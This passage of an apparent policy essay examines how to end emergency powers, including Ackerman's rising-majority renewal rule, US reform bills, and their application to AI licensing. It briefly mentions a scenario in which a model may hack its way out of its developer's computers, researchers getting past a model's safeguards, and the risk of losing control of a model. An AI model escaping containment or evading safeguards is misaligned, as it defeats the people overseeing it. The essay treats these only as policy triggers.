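The rule is meant to make renewal harder. Under an ordinary sunset clause, a governing party with a bare majority can renew emergency powers indefinitely, but if the required majority keeps rising, the party soon needs its opponents' votes. Ackerman thinks a president who knows this will use the powers more carefully from the start. He also thinks the rule helps legislators who fear blame, because they can vote for the emergency twice, when the public most wants reassurance, and then vote against extending it. In his illustration, the emergency ends because a vote of 79 to 21 in favour of extending it falls short of the required majority.

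It is less clear that the rule reduces blame. If 21 members out of 100 can end an emergency, voters can more easily hold each of them responsible for a later attack than if ending it took 50. But enough legislators may be willing to take that risk. Ackerman found that in the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, 115 members of the House had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80% of the votes it selected. That is about 26% of the House, enough to end an emergency at the last step if they voted together.

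A requirement for rising majorities measures how much legislators agree, which can differ greatly from how dangerous the threat is. Applying Ackerman's steps to four votes in the US House of Representatives shows the difference.

| Vote | Share of votes for keeping the power or emergency | Highest step it would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Five emergencies over foreign conflicts, July 2023 | About 93% or more | 80% |
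| Expiring surveillance powers, March 2020 | 67% | 60% |
| Section 702 surveillance, April 2026 | 55% | Simple majority |
| Border emergency, February 2019 | 43% | None |

The pattern is plausible, although members might have voted differently under another rule. The emergencies over foreign conflicts would have survived every step, because they burden few American voters. Section 702 would have failed at 60%, although officials called it one of their most useful powers. The rule therefore tends to end powers that divide the legislature, whether or not the threat continues. Ackerman partly recognises this, since he expected the rule to protect Muslims better in Europe, where they were a larger share of voters, than in the United States.

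South Africa's 1996 constitution contains a simpler version. The National Assembly can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once, for up to three months, by a simple majority. Every further extension, also of up to three months, needs a 60% majority. Ackerman called this a breakthrough but worried that the African National Congress, which then held 266 of the 400 seats, could renew an emergency alone. It has held only 159 seats since the 2024 election, so it would now need votes from other parties.

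No South African government has tested the 60% rule. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the government declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend it month by month without a vote in the assembly, and it lasted two years.

Something similar happened in Michigan, where the state's supreme court ended Governor Gretchen Whitmer's COVID-19 emergency in October 2020. Within days, the state health department issued new orders on masks and gatherings under another law, according to the Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026). The center, whose lawyers had helped bring the case, counts 30 Michigan laws that give officials emergency powers. A strict rule for renewing one kind of emergency achieves little if officials can get much the same powers under a looser law.

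Legislators could set an absolute time limit instead of relying on votes. Poland's president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, by up to 60. Ackerman rejects absolute limits because the powers would end even if everybody agreed that the danger continued, which would tempt officials to break the law. Kansas came close to an absolute limit. The Maine Wire (2021) reported that after 45 days, an emergency there could continue only if the State Finance Council agreed unanimously. A single member could therefore end the emergency, whatever the evidence.

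### Expiry unless Congress approves

American reformers have mostly focused on what happens when Congress does nothing. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency then continues as long as the president renews it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill to amend that law, would end a new emergency after 30 days unless both houses passed a resolution approving it, and would require another resolution for each yearly renewal. If Congress refused, the president could not declare an emergency over the same circumstances again during that term of office.

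The change would matter most when Congress is divided. To keep an emergency in force, a president would need a majority in both houses, rather than the 34 senators who can now sustain a veto. The border emergency of 2019 would have ended within weeks, and so would the one behind the tariffs on Canada if members had voted as they later did. But the foreign emergencies that the House refused to end in 2023 would easily have won approval. The bill deals with the veto and with emergencies that continue because nobody votes on them, but it does not help legislators judge whether a threat has ended or make them less afraid of blame.

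The bill also requires the president to estimate how long an emergency will last, or report that nobody can reasonably estimate it. For a continuing threat, presidents could honestly give the second answer every year. According to Delaware Public Media's *Gov. Meyer vetoes limit to governor's emergency orders* (2026), an emergency order in Delaware must explain what would make it possible to end the emergency. A governor can still renew the order every 30 days without limit, but this requirement is better because people can at least compare each renewal with the original explanation.

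Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act on 20 August 2026. An earlier version passed a House committee in September 2024 (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). A Senate committee approved a still earlier version 12 to 2 in July 2019 (POGO, *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*). Neither of those versions became law. A rival bill would require Congress's approval and limit any emergency to five years. Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) records no action on it after the House sent it to committees in June 2025.

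These reforms have support in both parties, but the official whose power they would limit can usually veto them. Delaware's legislature voted unanimously in 2026 to limit emergency orders to 180 days unless it agreed to extend them. Governor Matt Meyer vetoed the bill on 30 September, arguing that it would cause a constitutional standoff just when people needed decisive action. In 2022, Whitmer vetoed eight bills to limit emergency laws.

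The federal bills have also left a large gap. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that supports reform, explains that the 2024 versions exempted emergencies resting only on IEEPA, the law behind most sanctions. The 2026 bill also keeps some laws outside its new rules. An exemption for IEEPA would cover most emergencies now in force, including the one over investment in Chinese AI. In 2022 the Cato Institute proposed a separate rule for IEEPA. A declaration would lapse after 90 days unless Congress approved it, and Congress would have to reapprove it every year. A president would have time to freeze assets before their owners could move them, but Congress would still have to vote.

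### Separating declaration, use and review

Legislators voting on a renewal also need information that the government may not want to give them. Ackerman admits that requiring a larger majority for each renewal could make this worse, because officials who need opposition votes have more reason to hide their mistakes. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing side would choose one. The committees could see every document immediately and would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret if necessary.

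This addresses the problem Congress had in 2005, when the Justice Department had not provided the report Congress wanted on the Patriot Act. It would not be enough for AI, because a committee can read every document about an AI system and still not know how the system behaves. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the government place auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. Those auditors would need to report to the opposition-led committee as well as to the officials using emergency powers, so that legislators don't depend on those officials for information.

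The US government showed in June 2026 what can happen when one department both imposes restrictions and decides when to lift them. The Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions 19 days later, after Anthropic privately made promises about security. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government published no criteria for the decision.

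The shutdown was short, so it is hardly an example of permanent power. It ended because it concerned particular models and the government could bargain with one company. But outsiders could not tell whether the danger had gone or Anthropic had given the department what it wanted.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that a proposal from California's state government would let officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could then ask a court to block the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. The proposal appeared in November 2026 and needs the legislature's approval.

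A judge cannot say when AI in general has become safe, but can more easily decide whether one company has fixed a specific fault. Limiting each order to one company's fault works less well if the same fault keeps reappearing in other companies' models. Officials might then issue so many separate orders that they create a permanent system of control without any vote on the system as a whole.

### Narrower powers and separate emergencies

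Renewing an emergency need not mean renewing every power that came with it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would let Congress approve an emergency but remove some of the powers the president had listed. The president could not use those powers for that emergency again during the same term. A legislator who still feared the threat could then vote to continue the emergency but remove a power that officials had never needed. Australia's parliament might have done this with ASIO's power to detain people.

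A statute could also narrow the powers automatically over time. In a hypothetical AI emergency, officials might be able to block a training run in the first year, delay it for 90 days in the second, and only inspect it in the third. Agencies would then have less time to come to depend on the strongest powers. It makes more sense to narrow these powers than to reduce the number of developers they cover. AI becomes cheaper to train each year, so controls that covered fewer developers at each renewal would soon miss dangerous models.

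Emergency powers can spread to new uses as well as last for a long time. After 1950, American officials used an emergency declared over communism to rent offices and set wages. German law makes this harder because it has no general state of emergency. Johnson points out that it has four kinds, each with its own requirements. For example, parliament can declare a state of defence only over an actual or imminent armed attack, so a government could not use that declaration for a flood or a financial crisis. The declaration also requires a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat.

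Canada also separates natural disasters, threats to public order, international crises and war. Each category has a different time limit, from 30 days for public order to 120 for war, after which the government must seek an extension. Ackerman recommends the Canadian approach because powers suited to an invasion are too broad for a terrorist attack. But separate categories do not ensure that an emergency ends. Ackerman criticises Germany's state of defence for continuing until parliament votes to end it.

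Separating AI threats in this way would help limit emergency powers. If a government declared one emergency over cyberattacks and another over biological weapons, the first could end while the second continued. Under a single "AI emergency", officials could keep every power until the last danger had passed.

### Frazier's triggers for an AI emergency

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, argues that concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. He first proposes an objective trigger, a test that does not depend on an official's opinion, and also wants to limit the scope and duration of the powers. Another Cato writer, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, supports an objective threshold for catastrophic risk and would make the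 government argue for a shutdown before a judge.

In 2004, Ackerman proposed a similar restriction, which would allow an emergency only after a large attack had happened. If a "clear and present danger" were enough, he thought, leaders could nearly always cite a secret report of one, because security services have no reason to play down threats. An objective trigger is therefore a good safeguard against an emergency based only on the ongoing possibility of harm. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction, which Bernie Sanders cited in his speech, would not meet that requirement.

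But waiting for an attack is much safer with terrorism than with an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Ackerman would require an attack first because governments need to reassure the public after one, and he did not think terrorism threatened the existence of Western democracies. Some people, however, fear that AI could cause human extinction. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments agree on "red lines" or triggers in advance. One of their scenarios begins when tests show that a model may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's computers.

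Declaring an emergency based on what AI can do lets officials act before anybody is hurt, but the same test is a poor way to decide when the emergency ends. Developers will not forget how to build a model that can design a dangerous virus, so an emergency that lasted as long as such models were possible would never end. An emergency triggered by an incident is easier to end, because investigators can find the cause and a company can repair or delete the model. Where officials need to act on a capability alone, it would be safer for the trigger to start a fixed period in which the legislature writes ordinary rules.

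### Ending the emergency with ordinary law

Replacing emergency powers with ordinary law is the most direct way to end an emergency when the danger continues. Legislators then have to defend the powers as permanent, but they can set out who needs a licence, what evidence regulators must consider and how a company can appeal. Britain's Climate Change Act already addresses a long-term danger through ordinary law.

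Oren Gross fears that this only completes the process of normalisation. If legislators and judges stretch the law to fit a crisis, the new rules become the starting point for the next one. In *Chaos and Rules*, he would rather officials openly broke the law when they had to and then asked the public to forgive them, which would leave the law itself intact. Ackerman replies that once officials treat breaking the law as a virtue, they may try to keep the public frightened so that they can continue.

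The legal scholar Alan Greene proposed a different way to protect ordinary law during the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020. He argued that European governments should formally declare emergencies under the European Convention on Human Rights. He thought a declaration would keep the exceptional measures separate from ordinary law, whereas judges who approved lockdowns under the normal rules might permanently weaken those rules. This is a serious argument when an emergency will end. If it never ends, the separation also becomes permanent, leaving people without their ordinary rights or an ordinary law that they can debate.

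The right choice depends largely on the power. France's permanent law lets officials restrict the movements of people whom no court has convicted, so normalising that power is a real loss. Requiring a company to get a licence to train an unusually powerful AI model is different, because governments already license airlines, medicines and nuclear power stations, and few people think of those licences as emergency measures. The objection to normalisation becomes stronger if cheaper training means that small firms and individuals also need licences. A statute could address this by requiring a new vote before regulators extended the rules to smaller developers.

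Ordinary laws are also hard to correct. Lawfare warns that AI laws passed as policy experiments tend to remain in force without sunset clauses. If so, legislators may need to set an expiry date for the details of a licence system, even if the duty to regulate is permanent.

In the United States, the main difficulty is passing the law. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that this will be hard, partly because AI develops faster than Congress legislates. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for an AI law, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican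 representatives to override Trump's veto. If Congress cannot pass such a law, a later president who wants one will be tempted to declare an emergency instead, as campaigners urged Joe Biden to do over climate change.

### Two pauses in biological research

Biologists have twice temporarily stopped dangerous research even though nobody expected the danger to disappear. In a July 1974 letter, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or antibiotic resistance, and they wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them.

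Scientists generally complied. In February 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, they agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biological research, issued detailed guidelines. These required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments and banned a few. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as experience suggested that most of the research was safer than people had feared.

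The halt ended because scientists had agreed on precautions, though they did not yet know how dangerous the work was. The halt could be short because the rules that replaced it had no end date.

The second case began in October 2014, when the White House paused federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research after several accidents at government laboratories. This research can make a virus more contagious or harmful, and its aim is often to learn how a pandemic might begin. The pause covered experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It ended in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a special review for proposals involving potential pandemic viruses.

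The new review examined only a handful of projects, and critics argued that it missed risky work. Suspicion that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory made the dispute much fiercer. In 2024 Biden's administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, to last at least until officials had written another policy. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing it.

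An emergency measure can end properly and still prove necessary again, so the return of restrictions does not mean the first pause should have been permanent. Their return does show that review rules end a dispute only if people trust them. It also shows the weakness of a halt that lasts until officials write a policy, since officials can prolong it by not finishing the policy.

Both cases are only moderately good evidence about AI. The first halt was voluntary and the second worked through government grants, so neither gave officials emergency powers over private companies. Berg asked a fairly small group of scientists to delay work that few of them could sell. AI companies compete for enormous revenues, and many do not need public money. The pauses make it more plausible that a halt can end before the danger does, but they are weak evidence of whether companies would obey one.

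### A licence requirement under Ackerman's rule

Suppose that after a serious AI incident, a single-chamber legislature of 100 members requires a government licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The requirement lasts a year, and each renewal extends it by another year. Ackerman's majorities apply, but the legislature votes every year rather than every two months. The votes in this example are invented.

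| Vote | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 51 | 78 | In force for year 1 |
| First renewal | 60 | 74 | In force for year 2 |
| Second renewal | 70 | 72 | In force for year 3 |
| Third renewal, after another incident | 80 | 81 | In force for year 4 |
| Fourth renewal, after a quiet year | 80 | 68 | Lapses |

The requirement ends after four years, although more than two-thirds of the members want to keep it. It would continue if each renewal needed only a simple majority. If renewals came up every two months, as Ackerman proposed, the same votes would end it after eight months.

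If a simple majority can pass ordinary laws, the 68 members who lost the vote can enact a similar licence requirement as a permanent statute. That would take fewer votes than renewing the emergency requirement for a year. Ackerman's rule would have ended the emergency by pushing the legislature towards ordinary law, which is probably the right result for a licence requirement on a few large companies. It would be a much worse result for a power to detain people, because members who could no longer reach 80 votes might instead pass a permanent law with only 51.

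The gap between the two laws is dangerous because a company that regulators had refused could begin a 100-day training run the day after the lapse. If the legislature took six months to pass a statute, the run would finish first. Regulators could still restrict the finished model, but somebody might already have copied or stolen it. Nobody can reliably recall an AI model once it has spread, whereas a president who lifts sanctions by mistake can usually restore them.

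A veto makes this worse. Under American rules, 68% support in both chambers would be just enough to override a president who opposed the replacement statute. With 64%, the emergency would lapse and the president could block the statute. The president and about a third of legislators would have ended protection that nearly two-thirds wanted, without showing that the danger had passed.

Companies would also find it easier to end the requirement as time went on. They would need 50 members to defeat the first approval, but only 21 to defeat the third renewal. This is a drawback of using Ackerman's rule against a rich industry. He was mainly concerned about a government that exploits fear to keep power, and letting a small minority end the emergency helps guard against that. In an AI emergency, that minority might be acting for the companies that the licence was meant to restrain.

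Ackerman also proposed that after a lapse, the majority needed for a new emergency should fall only gradually, so that a government could not simply declare the emergency again. If the threshold fell once a year, the legislature in the example would need 80 votes for a new emergency during the first year after the lapse and 70 during the second. If a dangerous AI model appeared three months after the lapse but had not yet harmed anyone, 21 members could block an emergency response.

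The legislature could reduce these risks by holding each renewal vote six months before the requirement expired. The 68 members would then have time to pass an ordinary law while the licences were still in force. A separate, permanent duty to report large training runs would also help, because regulators would still know who was training which models if the negotiations failed.
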